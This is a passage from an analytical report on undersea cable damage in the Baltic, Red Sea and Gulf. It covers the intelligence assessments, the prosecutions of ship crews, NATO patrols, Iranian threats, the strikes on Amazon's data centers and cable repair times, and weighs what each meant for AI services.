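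de Kock (2025), also of RIPE NCC, found no added latency on 70% of the paths measured around the C-Lion1 cut, and more than 5 milliseconds on 20%. According to Belson's *Resilient Internet connectivity in Europe mitigates impact from multiple cable cuts*, Cloudflare, which sees a large share of the world's web traffic, observed little or no effect in the countries involved. Lithuania was more exposed, because the cable it lost supplied about a third of its internet bandwidth, as *Weaponized Interdependence or Shared Resilience* notes.

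Berkman Klein Center's *A Deep Dive Into the Baltic Sea Cable Cuts* (2024) quotes a later analysis that gives much of the credit to the region's many independent providers, which exchange traffic in several different places. This gave traffic diverse routes, and spare capacity also helped.

Delays of this size would barely affect an AI service. Even if a chat needed three round trips to start, an extra 20 milliseconds on each would delay the first words by only 0.06 seconds. Neither these studies nor the accounts of the court cases mention harm to a data center or an AI service. The most serious loss was the power cable, which took far longer to repair than the data cables.

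Test signals measure delay and loss but not spare capacity, so the region may have been closer to congestion than the results suggest. The results also cover only two cuts, about 18 hours apart, in a well-connected part of Europe. An attacker who broke many cables on the same night would strain the network much more.

### The evidence on intent

In January 2025, Miller, Dixon and Stanley-Becker reported in *Officials say undersea cable damage result of accidents, not Russian sabotage* an emerging consensus among American and European intelligence services that the damage involving three ships, the Newnew Polar Bear, the Yi Peng 3 and the Eagle S, was accidental. Officials said that intercepted communications and other secret evidence pointed to inexperienced crews on badly maintained ships. American officials said each case had a clear explanation that made an accident likely. Finland's main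 intelligence service agreed about the Eagle S, although officials cautioned that it might be impossible to rule out a Russian role.

Two months later, The Record's *European officials increasingly certain Baltic Sea cable breaks are accidental, not sabotage* reported growing support for this view among governments around the North and Baltic seas. Officials there had heard in briefings that cable faults had not risen out of proportion to the growth in shipping. Sanctions have put more old ships in the Baltic, which makes accidents more likely. Five days after the Eagle S incident, another tanker bound for a Russian port had engine failure and drifted in the Gulf of Finland, according to Fortune (2024).

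The cable industry's data also make an accident more plausible. Dragged anchors cause about 30% of the damage to submarine cables each year, according to the International Cable Protection Committee, an industry body. In 2008, one ship dragged its anchor for around 180 miles and damaged six cables. The committee says that when the bridge is near the stern of a large ship, the crew may not notice at once that an anchor has dropped in deep water. A European official said some captains would rather drag an anchor than argue with the crew about going out to the bow in bad weather.

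Skeptics doubt that a crew could drag an anchor without noticing. A German naval captain pointed out that the anchor and chain of a ship like the Eagle S weigh more than 100 metric tons and are very loud when dragged. Pekka Toveri, a former head of Finnish military intelligence, argued that a dropped anchor would pull a ship off course so noticeably that the crew would rush to stop it. Mike Plunkett, a naval analyst at the defense intelligence company Janes, called the chance of three such incidents in the region since 2023 "vanishingly small", though not zero.

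People who doubt that the damage was accidental are more convincing about the length of the drags than about the number of incidents. The Baltic is busy and has an average depth of only 55 meters, so an anchor dropped by mistake easily reaches the bottom. If ships are getting older and crews worse, several accidents in two years would not be very surprising. It is much harder to see how a crew could overlook a dragging anchor for a day and a half. But a crew that notices and doesn't bother to raise it is negligent or reckless, which is different from committing sabotage on behalf of a state.

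Russia's behavior elsewhere makes sabotage more plausible. Western officials accuse it of plotting to put incendiary devices on cargo planes, of planning to assassinate the head of a European arms manufacturer, and of hundreds of arson attacks and other acts of disruption. Its military unit GUGI studies Western infrastructure on the seabed. The Eagle S also broke a power cable just as the Baltic states were preparing to disconnect their grids from Russia's.

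Russia has a reason to avoid sabotaging cables in the Baltic, because it depends on the sea to export oil and sabotage gives NATO countries a reason to interfere with its tankers. One of the cables damaged in October 2023 was Russian. Investigators cannot determine from this what happened on a particular ship. The German Marshall Fund's *Tensions Under the Baltic Sea* described the public evidence of Russian involvement as inconclusive.

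The intelligence assessments deserve considerable weight because the services saw evidence that the skeptics didn't. But the officials spoke anonymously, the evidence is still secret, and some critics suspect that fear of escalation influenced the conclusions. The assessments also came almost a year before the Fitburg incident, which has produced by far the strongest public evidence of intent. Accident or negligence is the more likely explanation for the four earlier ships, but the evidence now favors intent for the Fitburg.

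### Who can prosecute a ship's crew

Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a state's power to act against a ship suspected of damaging a cable depends mainly on where the cable broke. Within 12 nautical miles of its coast, a state can apply its own criminal law. The exclusive economic zone lies beyond that and can extend to 200 nautical miles from the coast. A state may maintain and repair its cables there, but it has much less power over foreign ships.

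Under Article 97 of the convention, only the state whose flag a ship flies (the flag state) or the home country of the accused can prosecute crew for a collision or any other "incident of navigation" outside territorial waters. Article 113 requires every state to make it a crime for its own ships and people to break a cable willfully or through culpable negligence. This works if the flag state investigates, but many ships fly flags of convenience, meaning they are registered in a country with little connection to their owners and often little interest in what the ships do.

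The 1884 Convention for the Protection of Submarine Telegraph Cables already made it an offense to break a cable willfully or through culpable negligence, and left prosecution mainly to the flag state. It allowed warships to check a suspected ship's nationality, but not to arrest its crew.

The 1884 convention explicitly leaves states at war free to act as they choose. The 1907 Hague Regulations forbid an occupying army to seize or destroy cables that connect occupied territory with a neutral country, except in cases of absolute necessity, and require compensation when peace is made. Otherwise the general law of armed conflict applies. A cable is a lawful target only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage, and the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with that advantage. A cable that carried both military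 orders and chatbot answers might meet that test, but one that served only civilians would not. States attacked cables in both world wars.

### The Finnish trials

Finland charged the captain and two other officers of the Eagle S in August 2025. That October, the Helsinki District Court dismissed the case because it considered the dragged anchor an incident of navigation. Under that classification, only the Cook Islands, Georgia or India could have prosecuted the men. Henrik Ringbom, a professor of maritime law, called the result "completely unreasonable", since ships with an indifferent flag state could go on breaking cables without consequences.

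The Helsinki Court of Appeal overturned the dismissal on August 27, 2026. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Has the Eagle Landed?* (2026), the court first decided that the alleged crime had taken place both in Finland, because the damage had its effects there, and in the Cook Islands, whose flag the ship flew. It then considered whether Article 97 still prevented Finland from prosecuting.

The court accepted that the anchor might first have dropped by accident. But when Finnish authorities called the ship at 3:20 p.m., the crew falsely said that both anchors were raised and secured. The tanker sailed on for about 90 km and more than three hours, still dragging an anchor, and cut four more cables. The judges unanimously held that what happened after the call was not an accident, so Article 97 did not apply.

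The ruling sent the case back to the District Court for trial, although the Supreme Court could still grant leave to appeal. The three men deny the charges and have left Finland, so a conviction might be hard to enforce.

On November 5, 2026, the District Court sentenced the Fitburg's captain to three years and six months in prison and its boatswain, who was responsible for the anchor, to two years and ten months. This was the first conviction over the Baltic incidents, according to The Maritime Executive's *Finland Jails Captain and Boatswain for “Intentional” Anchor Dragging* (2026).

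Prosecutors did not claim that the captain had ordered anyone to lower the anchor, or that the boatswain had helped to lower it. Their case relied on what the men must have known:

- The anchor was up when the ship left Saint Petersburg, and its locking mechanism worked.
- Drag marks on the seabed reached the edge of Russian waters, so the anchor must have gone down before the ship left them.
- The ship kept dragging the anchor for about two hours after Finnish authorities first made contact.

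The court concluded that the captain had accepted the dragging of the anchor and that the boatswain had helped it continue. It also found that the purpose was to do as much damage to Finnish society as possible, and that only chance had limited the damage. The evidence that the two men knew about the anchor looks strong. The finding about their purpose requires a larger inference, and nobody has shown who lowered the anchor or why. The court did not examine whether Russia was behind the damage.

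Both men deny wrongdoing and dispute Finland's jurisdiction, and the captain plans to appeal, according to gCaptain's *Finnish Court Jails Cargo Ship Captain, Crew Member* (2026).

A call from the coast to the ship was important in both Finnish cases. Until a crew gets such a call, it can plausibly say it didn't know its anchor was down, but a false answer or a decision to keep sailing after the call becomes evidence. A prompt call can also save cables farther along the ship's route.

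### Hong Kong and Taiwan

A prosecution can go very differently when the flag state brings it, as in the Newnew Polar Bear case. Hong Kong charged the captain, Wan Wenguo, with criminal damage to the pipeline. Prosecutors dropped the charge on November 18, 2026, shortly before the trial, because they considered the evidence insufficient. Key witnesses from mainland China had not come to testify, according to Demokraatti's *Kaasuputkikatkojaksi epäilty kapteeni vapautui syytteistä* (2026). Wan's lawyers had said the damage was an accident.

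The captain, Wan, admitted to two lesser navigation offenses and was fined about $500, and the shipping company paid about $200. Mok (2026), in *A Tale of Two Undersea Cables Sabotages*, puts the cost of repairs at €35 million to €40 million and argues that countries whose infrastructure is damaged need to pursue such cases themselves. The dropped charge shows only that the Hong Kong prosecutors could not or would not prove their case, not whether Wan was guilty.

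Taiwan faced a much easier legal question when the Hong Tai 58, a Chinese ship registered in Togo, cut a cable between Taiwan's main island and the outlying Penghu islands in February 2025. The break was inside Taiwan's territorial waters, so its courts did not need permission from Togo or China to try the case. Prosecutors charged the captain with intentional damage in April, and a court sentenced him to three years in prison on June 12, less than four months after the incident.

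All these cases concern people on the ships. The owners of Estlink 2 are seeking about €105 million from three ship's officers, who are very unlikely to have that much money. The Finnish court ordered the two men from the Fitburg to pay about €1.9 million in damages. Finland later released both ships. The threat of prison may well deter careless or bribed sailors, but a government that secretly ordered sabotage would lose little by abandoning them.

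### NATO's patrols

NATO promised more patrols within days of the Eagle S incident. In January 2025, its secretary general, Mark Rutte, announced Baltic Sentry, an operation with frigates, aircraft and a small fleet of naval drones. Britain leads a separate warning system, Nordic Warden, which uses AI to analyze ships' reported positions and other data for signs of danger to cables.

The effect of all this is hard to measure. Windward counts ships that drift slowly over or near pipelines and cables, which can be a way to map them. In 2025, the count fell by 5% in the Baltic, to 526 vessels, but rose by 52% in the North Sea and 88% in the South China Sea region. The patrols may have contributed to the difference, but a 5% fall is small, and ships can also drift for harmless reasons, such as waiting for a berth.

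The gaps between incidents aren't good evidence that the patrols work either. The gap between the Latvian cable break and the Fitburg incident, while the patrols were under way, was eleven months, which is shorter than the thirteen months between the Newnew Polar Bear and Yi Peng 3 incidents, before the patrols began.

Surveillance is more clearly useful once a ship starts to do damage. When a cable operator reported a fault on New Year's Eve 2025, Finnish authorities soon identified the Fitburg and eventually stopped it. They were too late to save two cables, but the ship did no further damage, and they could collect evidence while the crew was still on board.

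### The Russian exercise near Svalbard

In spring 2026, Britain, Norway and the United States interrupted a Russian exercise near Norway's Svalbard archipelago in the Arctic. Two Western officials told Reuters anonymously that GUGI was using deep-sea submersibles to rehearse attacks on cables with a new weapon. The allies tracked and confronted the Russian vessels, which left without completing the exercise or damaging anything.

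The officials said the weapon was designed to disable cables without leaving evidence of who was responsible. They would not explain how it worked. British and Norwegian officials took their findings to Moscow to show they knew about the weapon, hoping to discourage its use. Britain and Norway had disclosed a covert Russian operation in April, but not the weapon. Russia's Defense Ministry did not respond to questions, and the Kremlin denies sabotaging NATO countries.

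If the account is accurate, Russia is preparing to attack cables in a war with NATO, including cables far too deep for an anchor to reach. This would not show that it ordered the incidents in the Baltic, because a state can prepare for wartime attacks without carrying them out in peacetime. Dragging an anchor from a commercial ship also requires no secret technology.

The exercise does suggest that identifying the attacker could become harder. Investigators in the Baltic at least had a ship to board and a crew to question. After an attack by a submersible, they might have neither, unless somebody had been following it. The allies were doing so in this case, and Norway's defense minister said the operation proved that Russia could not act there unseen. One successful interception can't prove that, because any operation the allies missed would not be in the news.

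### Frazier's proposals for American law

American law on cable damage is weak. The Submarine Cable Act of 1888 sets a fine of $5,000 for breaking a cable willfully and $500 for breaking one through negligence. *Deterring Cable Sabotage in the AI Era* (Frazier, 2026) notes that the fine for breaking a cable on purpose is probably less than the cost of a vacation in Europe. New Zealand's maximum fine is about $150,000, and Singapore fined a construction company $220,000 in 2022 for breaking several telecommunication cables.

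Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, wants Congress to raise the fines at least to international levels. To get or renew a license to land a cable, an operator would also have to either install modern sensors and promptly report suspicious activity, or pay a higher fee to help fund government monitoring. Other proposals include protection zones around cables, stricter rules for burying them, a requirement for diverse routes and guaranteed access to repair ships.

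These measures are meant to make an attack less attractive by making it more expensive, less likely to succeed or less damaging. Most of them would also help against fishing gear and careless anchoring, which break far more cables than saboteurs do, so they would be useful even if every incident in the Baltic turned out to be an accident.

Frazier overstates what is at stake for AI, however, by arguing that the resilience of undersea cables sets the limit on American ambitions in AI. The essay quotes a Meta executive who says that data centers without connections are just "really expensive warehouses". This is a fair description of a data center that sells its services abroad and has lost every link to its customers, but a training run in Wisconsin could continue without any submarine cables.

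A $150,000 fine would do little to deter a hostile state that thought an American cable was worth damaging, especially if the ship's captain had to pay it. Higher fines could still persuade shipowners to maintain their anchors. Better sensors would probably help more against sabotage, because the Fitburg prosecution depended on finding the ship while it was still dragging its anchor.

Even a much tougher American law might not apply to every ship. Frazier thinks the 1888 act could cover commercial vessels that break cables near the American coast. But if a foreign ship broke a cable 100 nautical miles offshore, prosecutors could face the same argument about jurisdiction that has delayed the Eagle S case since 2025.

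## Cable damage in the Red Sea and the Gulf

Two sets of cable repairs in the Red Sea have taken five or six months, compared with 10 to 33 days for the damaged Baltic data cables. Far more long-distance traffic also depends on the Red Sea cables. Cuts there have slowed cloud services across several countries but have not stopped them. The nearby Gulf states are building AI campuses largely to sell computing abroad, so a cable cut would hurt customers and operators most there. When Iran attacked computing in the Gulf in March 2026, however, it hit data centers.

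### Why so many cables share one corridor

The shortest sea route between Europe and Asia runs through the Mediterranean, across a strip of Egypt and down the Red Sea. Cables that avoid this corridor have to either go around Africa by sea or cross several countries by land, where trouble in any one country can break the connection. One overland route linked Jeddah, Amman, Damascus and Istanbul until the Syrian civil war severed it, according to the law firm Steptoe.

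At its southern end, the Red Sea narrows to the Bab el-Mandeb, a strait 14 miles (23 km) wide between Yemen and Africa. Fifteen cables pass through it, according to Newsday. TeleGeography's *What We Know (And Don't) About Multiple Cable Faults* explains that the shape of the seabed, permit problems and environmental rules can force builders to lay cables close together.

CSIS's *Red Sea Cable Damage Reveals Soft Underbelly of Global Economy* gives two widely repeated figures for traffic through the strait: 90% of communications between Europe and Asia, and 17% of the world's internet traffic. The first has a good source in Mauldin's *The Red Sea* (2024), which used TeleGeography's data to estimate that Red Sea cables carried over 90% of all Europe–Asia capacity. The same cables provided over half of many countries' bandwidth to other parts of the world.

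The 17% figure looks much too high. In October 2026, Mauldin put the Red Sea's share at about 3% of global international demand and around 10% of traffic between world regions, according to The Straits Times' *Iran has detailed plans to hit Gulf undersea cables if war resumes* (2026). International demand excludes data that stays within one country, so the Red Sea's share of all internet traffic should be lower than 3%. The corridor can carry nearly all the capacity between Europe and Asia and still carry little of the world's traffic, because most traffic doesn't travel between them.

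### The Rubymar and the cuts of February 2024

In mid-February 2024, the Houthis, the armed movement that controls Yemen's capital, hit the cargo ship Rubymar with ballistic missiles. They had been attacking ships in the area over the war in Gaza. The crew dropped an anchor and abandoned the ship, which drifted until it sank on March 2 with 41,000 tons of fertilizer on board.

On February 24, while the Rubymar was adrift, three cables broke nearby: Seacom/TGN-Eurasia, AAE-1 and Europe India Gateway (EIG). Some reports counted four because they treated Seacom and TGN-Eurasia, two names for the same cable, as separate cables. EIG had been out of service since early December, so its second break made little difference.

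In *What Caused the Red Sea Submarine Cable Cuts?*, Madory used changes in internet routes to work out the order in which the other two cables, Seacom and AAE-1, failed. Networks in East Africa began losing connections at 09:46 UTC, which suggests that Seacom failed then. Networks along AAE-1's path toward Asia began losing connections about five minutes later.

The Rubymar's anchor most likely damaged the cables, according to both the White House and an industry group cited in Insurance Journal's *Houthi-Sunk Ship Seen as Likely Cause of Severed Red Sea Cables* (2024). In December, a Houthi-allied Telegram channel had hinted at attacks on cables, but the Houthi telecommunications ministry disowned the threat and later denied any involvement in the damage. TeleGeography knew of no public evidence of a direct attack. The Houthis therefore probably damaged the cables as a side effect of their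 open attack on the ship.

Estimates of how much traffic the cuts affected differ widely. The Hong Kong telecom company HGC said 25%. Eight months later, the network company RETN put the figure at close to 70% of the data flow between Europe and Asia (Wooden, 2024, *Red Sea cable cuts’ impact was ‘severely underestimated’*). RETN relied on diagnostics from its own network and reports from internet providers in Southeast Asia, so its figure may describe that region better than the whole route. Both companies sell network services, and "affected" traffic includes data that still arrived by a slower path.

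Eleven of the 14 cables that TeleGeography counted in the Red Sea were not part of the incident. Traffic could also go south around Africa or east through Asia and the United States. Etisalat, a carrier in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), lost two international suppliers on one route and shifted to others. Networks with fewer suppliers did worse. A Saudi research institution lost a route because only one carrier, Tata, served it. Measurements also showed drops in connectivity in Tanzania, Kenya, Uganda and Mozambique.

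*Navigating Hostile Waters* (Mauldin, 2026) reports that the repairs took six months, partly because crews needed permits to work in waters where the Houthis were still firing at ships.

### The cuts of September 2025

Four cables failed on the night of September 5, 2025: SEA-ME-WE-4, IMEWE, FALCON and EIG. EIG had also been damaged in 2024. Madory (2025), in *Subsea Cables Parted in Red Sea Again*, found that carriers in the UAE and India lost some of their international suppliers just after 22:30 UTC. The two main carriers in the UAE, Etisalat and du, lost two suppliers each. Part of Yemen's network fell back on satellites.

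Microsoft published the most detailed account by a cloud company, in a series of status notices for its cloud platform, Azure. The first, preserved in IsDown's *Multiple subsea fiber cuts in the Red Sea impacting global communications* (2025), listed a start time of 05:45 UTC on September 6. In it, Microsoft warned of higher latency for traffic that crossed the Middle East and began or ended in Asia or Europe. Its engineers were rerouting traffic and asking providers in the region about additional capacity. The company wanted to warn customers before demand rose at the start of the working week.

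Later that day, Microsoft said it was no longer detecting any issues with Azure, as Barton (2025), in *Microsoft Says Azure Service Fine After Red Sea Cables Cut*, reported. That didn't mean that latency was back to normal. A notice of September 9, copied in IsDown's *Increased network latency on traffic routes through the Middle East* (2025), said that:

- rerouting had kept traffic flowing without interruption;
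- some traffic that used to cross the Middle East would stay slower until crews repaired the cables "over the coming weeks";
- traffic that did not cross the Middle East was unaffected.

Microsoft planned to take the warning off its public status page on September 10, after several days of stable operation. IsDown lists this incident as lasting about 18 hours, but that can't be the length of the slowdown, because Microsoft still expected it to continue for weeks.

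The repairs took longer than Microsoft had expected. According to Mauldin, three of the four cables were out for five months, and the fourth was still out of service in March 2026. Normal speeds may have returned sooner for Azure's customers, because Microsoft was also looking for other ways to reduce the latency.

### How much slower the clouds became

Microsoft got most of the bad press because it had told customers about the problem. Madory measured delays between data centers and found that Amazon's and Google's clouds had slowed too, and that Microsoft's cloud, Azure, might have been among the least affected. Amazon's connection between Mumbai and Frankfurt was slower for days. Delays also increased between Amazon's data centers in Bahrain and Singapore, Google's in Tel Aviv and Mumbai, and Microsoft's in Dublin and Mumbai.

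Each company in these examples controlled both ends of the connection, which normally makes it easier to switch to a backup route. But their private networks depended on the same few cables as everyone else's.

After the Red Sea cuts, latency rose by 100 to 200 milliseconds for international traffic on the routes Hicks examined in *Diving Into the Red Sea Cable Cuts & More Outage News*, with negligible packet loss. Adding 10,000 to 20,000 km of fiber to a route would increase round-trip time by the same amount. The increase was at least five times the one after the Baltic cuts of November 2024. Even so, a chatbot that needed three round trips to start its answer would begin at most 0.6 seconds late.

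The damage disrupted nearby traffic more severely. Routes through the Saudi port of Jeddah had packet loss as well as delays, and customers in Dubai had trouble reaching India through them. Riyadh also had packet loss because its international traffic typically passes through Jeddah to reach the submarine cables. An AI service in Riyadh could have become unreliable for foreign users, while one in Frankfurt would only have been slow for users in Mumbai.

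The cuts affected at least ten countries in Africa, Asia and the Middle East. Madory told Newsday that "nobody's completely offline", although each provider had lost part of its international capacity. Several large cables on the same route, including SEA-ME-WE-5, AAE-1 and PEACE, were undamaged.

### The evidence on the cause in 2025

Some early coverage, such as ITPro's *Microsoft warns of slow Azure traffic*, described the damage as a suspected Houthi attack. The International Cable Protection Committee soon said that early independent analysis indicated commercial shipping was the probable cause. Madory's working assumption was that one ship had dragged its anchor across all four cables.

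This explanation is plausible because dragged anchors cause around 60 cable faults a year worldwide, and ships waiting to enter the Suez Canal often anchor in shallow parts of the Red Sea. In February 2012, long before the Houthis began firing at ships, an anchor cut three Red Sea cables at once.

The evidence is thinner than in the Baltic, though, where investigators recovered an anchor and questioned crews. Neither the committee nor Madory named a ship. Early reports placed the damage near Jeddah, but the Saudi authorities and the companies that managed the cables did not confirm this. An accident is the best explanation mainly because such accidents are common and nobody has produced evidence of an attack.

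### Threats to cables during the war with Iran

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran around the end of February 2026. The war drew attention to the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow exit from the Gulf, where six submarine cables were in service and three more were under construction. In late April, Oman Observer reported that the region's submarine cables had not been damaged so far.

Iran's statements became more threatening over the year. In April, it called the cables in the strait a vulnerable point for the region's digital economy (Maccioni, 2026). On May 9, a military spokesman said Iran would "impose fees on internet cables". The ship-tracking firm Windward said this had led Alcatel Submarine Networks, a major cable installer, to pause all its repairs in the region, but Alcatel had not yet responded to questions from The National (2026).

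Windward also wrongly called the Gulf the main remaining data link between Europe and Asia. Mauldin notes that cables between the two continents are at least about 900 miles (1,450 km) from the Strait of Hormuz. Less than 1% of international bandwidth goes through the strait.

The threats became more specific in October. A senior officer in Iran's Revolutionary Guards said on October 21 that Iran could target seven cables in the strait if an enemy attacked its infrastructure. Two security officials then told Reuters anonymously that Iran had detailed plans to attack cables and would try to prevent repairs. Another senior official, Mohsen Rezaei, warned that data centers and AI facilities linked to the United States could also be targets. Alex Vatanka, an analyst quoted in The Straits Times, thinks Iran wants Gulf governments and American executives to worry about their investments and put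 pressure on President Trump.

In November, Ynet's *Iran-linked ships spotted hovering over subsea internet cables after threats, report says* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report about four ships linked to Iran. Three were tankers under American sanctions and one was a small fishing boat. According to Windward, they slowed, circled or stopped over cable routes in the Gulf of Oman. The fishing boat stayed above two cables from October 21 to 26, and one tanker circled above another for more than four hours. All four turned off their tracking systems at some point.

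Windward said this behavior was consistent with surveying the cables or placing explosives. The ships had sailed normally until they reached the cables, which looks suspicious. But tankers under sanctions often turn off their tracking systems to hide their trade, and two of these were empty and might have been waiting for cargo. Nobody reported finding explosives, and there was no mention of Iran cutting a cable in this account or the Reuters interviews.

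Ships in the Red Sea were also in danger again. In July, the Houthis attacked Saudi oil installations on the coast, and fewer ships then passed through the Bab el-Mandeb, according to CNA's *Red Sea shipping slows after Houthi attack on Saudi Arabia, data shows* (2026). If the Houthis damage another ship there, it could drag its anchor across cables, as the Rubymar probably did, even if nobody intends to cut them.

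### New cables that builders could not finish

The fighting has already slowed cable construction. By March 2026, problems in the Red Sea had held up five projects: 2Africa, India Europe Xpress, Raman, SeaMeWe-6 and Africa-1. Yemen's civil war had caused trouble there even before the attacks on shipping, because rival authorities claimed the right to issue permits for the same waters.

The Red Sea is hard to bypass. The builders of SeaMeWe-6 had hoped to avoid it with a branch through the Gulf to Bahrain and then over land across Saudi Arabia, but the war reached the Gulf before they finished. Meta suspended work on 2Africa in mid-March, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Stuck in Hostile Waters*. The full 2Africa system is meant to serve more than three billion people.

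The Qatari telecom company Ooredoo is building Fibre in Gulf (FIG), a $500 million cable that will link the Gulf states. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Ooredoo could not get cable-laying ships through the Strait of Hormuz, so it was surveying the seabed elsewhere and building the land sections of the route.

These delays could matter more for AI than any single break. When one cable is damaged, the others keep working, but if a region's computing grows for several years without new cables, the region uses up its spare cable capacity.

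### Gulf campuses that sell computing abroad

Saudi Arabia and the UAE have spent billions on AI infrastructure and want to export computing much as they export oil. In May 2026, WIRED Middle East's *The Gulf's AI Boom Has an Undersea Cable Problem* described the cables they need to do this as a growing strategic vulnerability. Kotkin and Slavin, in an analysis that Iran Daily reprinted, also argue that Gulf companies can't win customers outside the region without data connections to them.

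The Gulf states don't all depend on the same cables. Most of the UAE's submarine cables come ashore on the Gulf of Oman, outside the Strait of Hormuz, and most of Saudi Arabia's international bandwidth arrives through the Red Sea. Kuwait, Bahrain and Qatar have land links to Saudi Arabia, and Kuwait has another to Iraq, according to Mauldin of TeleGeography. Ynet says that these three countries and Iraq rely entirely on cables through the strait for their international connections. Where the two sources disagree, on Kuwait, Bahrain and Qatar, TeleGeography is the better one because it collects data on both land and submarine networks.

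Every Gulf state would therefore keep some connection even if all the cables in the strait broke. But Mauldin warns that the land networks may not have enough capacity for the rerouted traffic, and that fighting can damage them too.

An AI campus could still get by on a small part of that capacity. The hypothetical campus of 100,000 chips would need about a fifth of one fiber pair to stream text at full speed. Steptoe says a land cable can hold up to about 144 pairs, so even one good land route could carry the text output of many such campuses. A campus that had already reserved capacity on such a route could keep answering customers in Europe.

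Several companies are now building or planning such routes:

| Project | Backers | Route | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SilkLink, $800 million | Saudi Arabia's stc Group | 4,500 km of fiber, reviving the old land route through Syria | Depends on peace in Syria |
| WorldLink, $700 million | Iraqi and Emirati companies | Under the Gulf from the UAE to Iraq, then over land to Turkey | Avoids the Red Sea but not the Gulf |
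| Connections across the Middle East, over $400 million by 2030 | Microsoft | Land and sea | Some of it is still under the sea |

Syria's state telecom company blamed sabotage for damage to the country's cable to Egypt in June 2026, according to Telecompaper. Syria moved traffic to a submarine cable to Cyprus and an overland line through Turkey, as ServerNews' *Сирия подозревает, что подводный интернет-кабель, связывающий страну с Египтом, повреждён* (2026) reports. The damaged cable was in the Mediterranean and separate from SilkLink's fiber. But if the company is right, saboteurs are already active in a country that Gulf traffic may soon cross.

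A campus that rents its chips to foreign developers for training is less exposed to cable cuts than one that runs models for those developers' customers. But many of the developers' engineers probably work abroad, and after a cut they would need a land link or a satellite connection to fix a stalled training run.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

In early March 2026, Iranian drones hit two of Amazon's cloud facilities in the UAE and damaged a third in Bahrain by landing nearby. Amazon reported structural damage, power loss, and water damage from fighting the fires, according to Fortune (2026). Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that the company expected a prolonged recovery "given the nature of the physical damage".

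Amazon divides each of its cloud regions into zones, separate data centers that can take over from one another. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) reports that the strikes disabled two of the three zones in the UAE and impaired one in Bahrain. Customers who had prepared for the loss of one zone were not prepared to lose two. Payment companies, several large banks, and the ride-hailing and food-delivery service Careem had outages.

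Amazon told affected customers to restore their systems from remote backups and move their work out of the Middle East. Some couldn't because national rules required them to keep their data in the country, so they had to wait for the local data centers to recover.

On April 30, two months after the war began, Amazon said that neither region could yet support customers' applications. It had stopped billing customers there, and full recovery was likely to take several more months, for a total of nearly half a year, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026).

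| | Red Sea cable cuts, September 2025 | Data center strikes, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What broke | Four submarine cables | Three Amazon facilities |
| Effect on cloud services | Slower connections on some routes | Services failed, and customers had to leave |
| Reach | At least ten countries, mostly with mild effects | Two cloud regions and their customers, with severe effects |
| Repair | Five months for three cables, longer for the fourth | Nearly half a year expected |
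| How customers coped | Networks rerouted most traffic for them | Restored backups elsewhere, if they had any and the law allowed it |

The repair times are similar, but the strikes disrupted service more than the cable cuts did. Amazon's Bahrain region went through both events. The cable cuts in 2025 slowed its connections to Singapore and other places, but other cables could take over the traffic. Two months after the strikes in 2026, the region still couldn't support customers' applications, and other data centers could take over the work only if customers had already copied their data to them.

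The comparison is limited because Amazon's facilities were general-purpose cloud data centers, and their outages don't show directly what would happen to a large AI campus. The cable cuts also left many other cables working. An attacker who broke every link to a Gulf campus would do far more damage to its business than a ship probably did in 2025 by breaking four cables.

Iran has so far struck data centers and only threatened cables, but that choice is weak evidence about which kind of attack works better. Iran was already firing drones and missiles across the Gulf, so it could reach Amazon's buildings without ships. In an open war, it also had little need for the deniability that dragging an anchor across a cable can offer. Iran and its allies have long attacked pipelines, refineries and oil fields in the region, and CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* warns that they could come to see data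 centers and cables as similar targets.

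## Repair time and the shortage of repair ships

A broken cable does harm only until a crew repairs it. Repairs on land usually take hours or days. Repairs at sea take one to three weeks if a ship is free and permits come quickly, but repairs in the Red Sea took six months in 2024. Only about 22 ships worldwide are under contract to repair undersea cables. That is enough for ordinary accidents, but a dozen cuts in one region on the same day could keep the local ships busy for two months.

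### How a ship repairs a cable

Engineers on shore first locate the fault, often by sending a pulse down the cable and timing its echo. An echo that returns after 10 milliseconds, for example, comes from a break roughly 1,000 km away. The echo gives only the distance along the cable, so the engineers still need to know where the cable lies. *Problems Faced by Industry in Subsea Cable Repair* (Drew, 2011) warns that an anchor may have dragged it off its route, perhaps into waters where the crew needs a different country's permission.

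The repair company then chooses a ship, applies for permits and loads spare cable. The head of Orange Marine, a repair company, told The National (2025) that the company's ships must be able to sail within 24 hours and that loading takes between an hour and a day.

At the site, the crew drags a hooked tool called a grapnel along the seabed, or sends down a remotely operated vehicle, to find and lift the cable. They cut out the damaged part and splice in a new piece. The ship must stay in place for 24 hours or more for each joint, so bad weather can stop the work. Afterwards the crew lays the cable back on the seabed, buries it where necessary and tests it.

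The permit times below are from Drew and may have changed since 2011. The other times are from the *Report of the Working Groups* (2026), which the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, produced with the International Cable Protection Committee.

| Step | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Locating the fault | 1 to 3 days |
| Getting permits | None needed in some waters, 1 to 6 weeks or more in others |
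| Choosing a ship, planning and loading spare cable | 3 to 5 days |
| Sailing to the fault | 2 to 5 days, but more than 10 in remote areas |
| Recovering the cable | A few hours to several days |
| Splicing | 1 to 3 days |
| Laying the cable back and burying it | 1 to 2 days |
| Final tests | Less than a day |

Excluding time for permits, the repair steps take 8 to about 22 days in total. Panayamadam (2026), in *Strengthening Subsea Cable Resilience Through Protection and Restoration*, gives an average of 15 days in the North Atlantic and at least 30 in the Asia-Pacific region. But SubTel Forum's *Submarine Cable Faults, Repair and Resilience* cautions that "typical" times can mislead because repair times depend so much on location. Africa's one permanent repair ship is based in Cape Town and takes more than 10 days to reach the north of the continent. After Japan's 2011 earthquake, a crew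 spent more than 10 days just recovering one cable and had to abandon 42 km of it.

The cables that AI companies are building may take longer to repair. ITU notes that splicing has become slower as cables have come to contain more fibers and to use fibers with several cores, like those in Meta's planned Petal cable.

Repairs on land are much faster because a crew can drive to the break. After vandals cut 13 cables in California in 2025, the longest outages lasted 30 hours. The fiber between AI training sites is mostly on land, so a single cut that split a training run would probably delay it by a day or two, unless a flood or landslide had destroyed the route itself.

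### Waiting for permission

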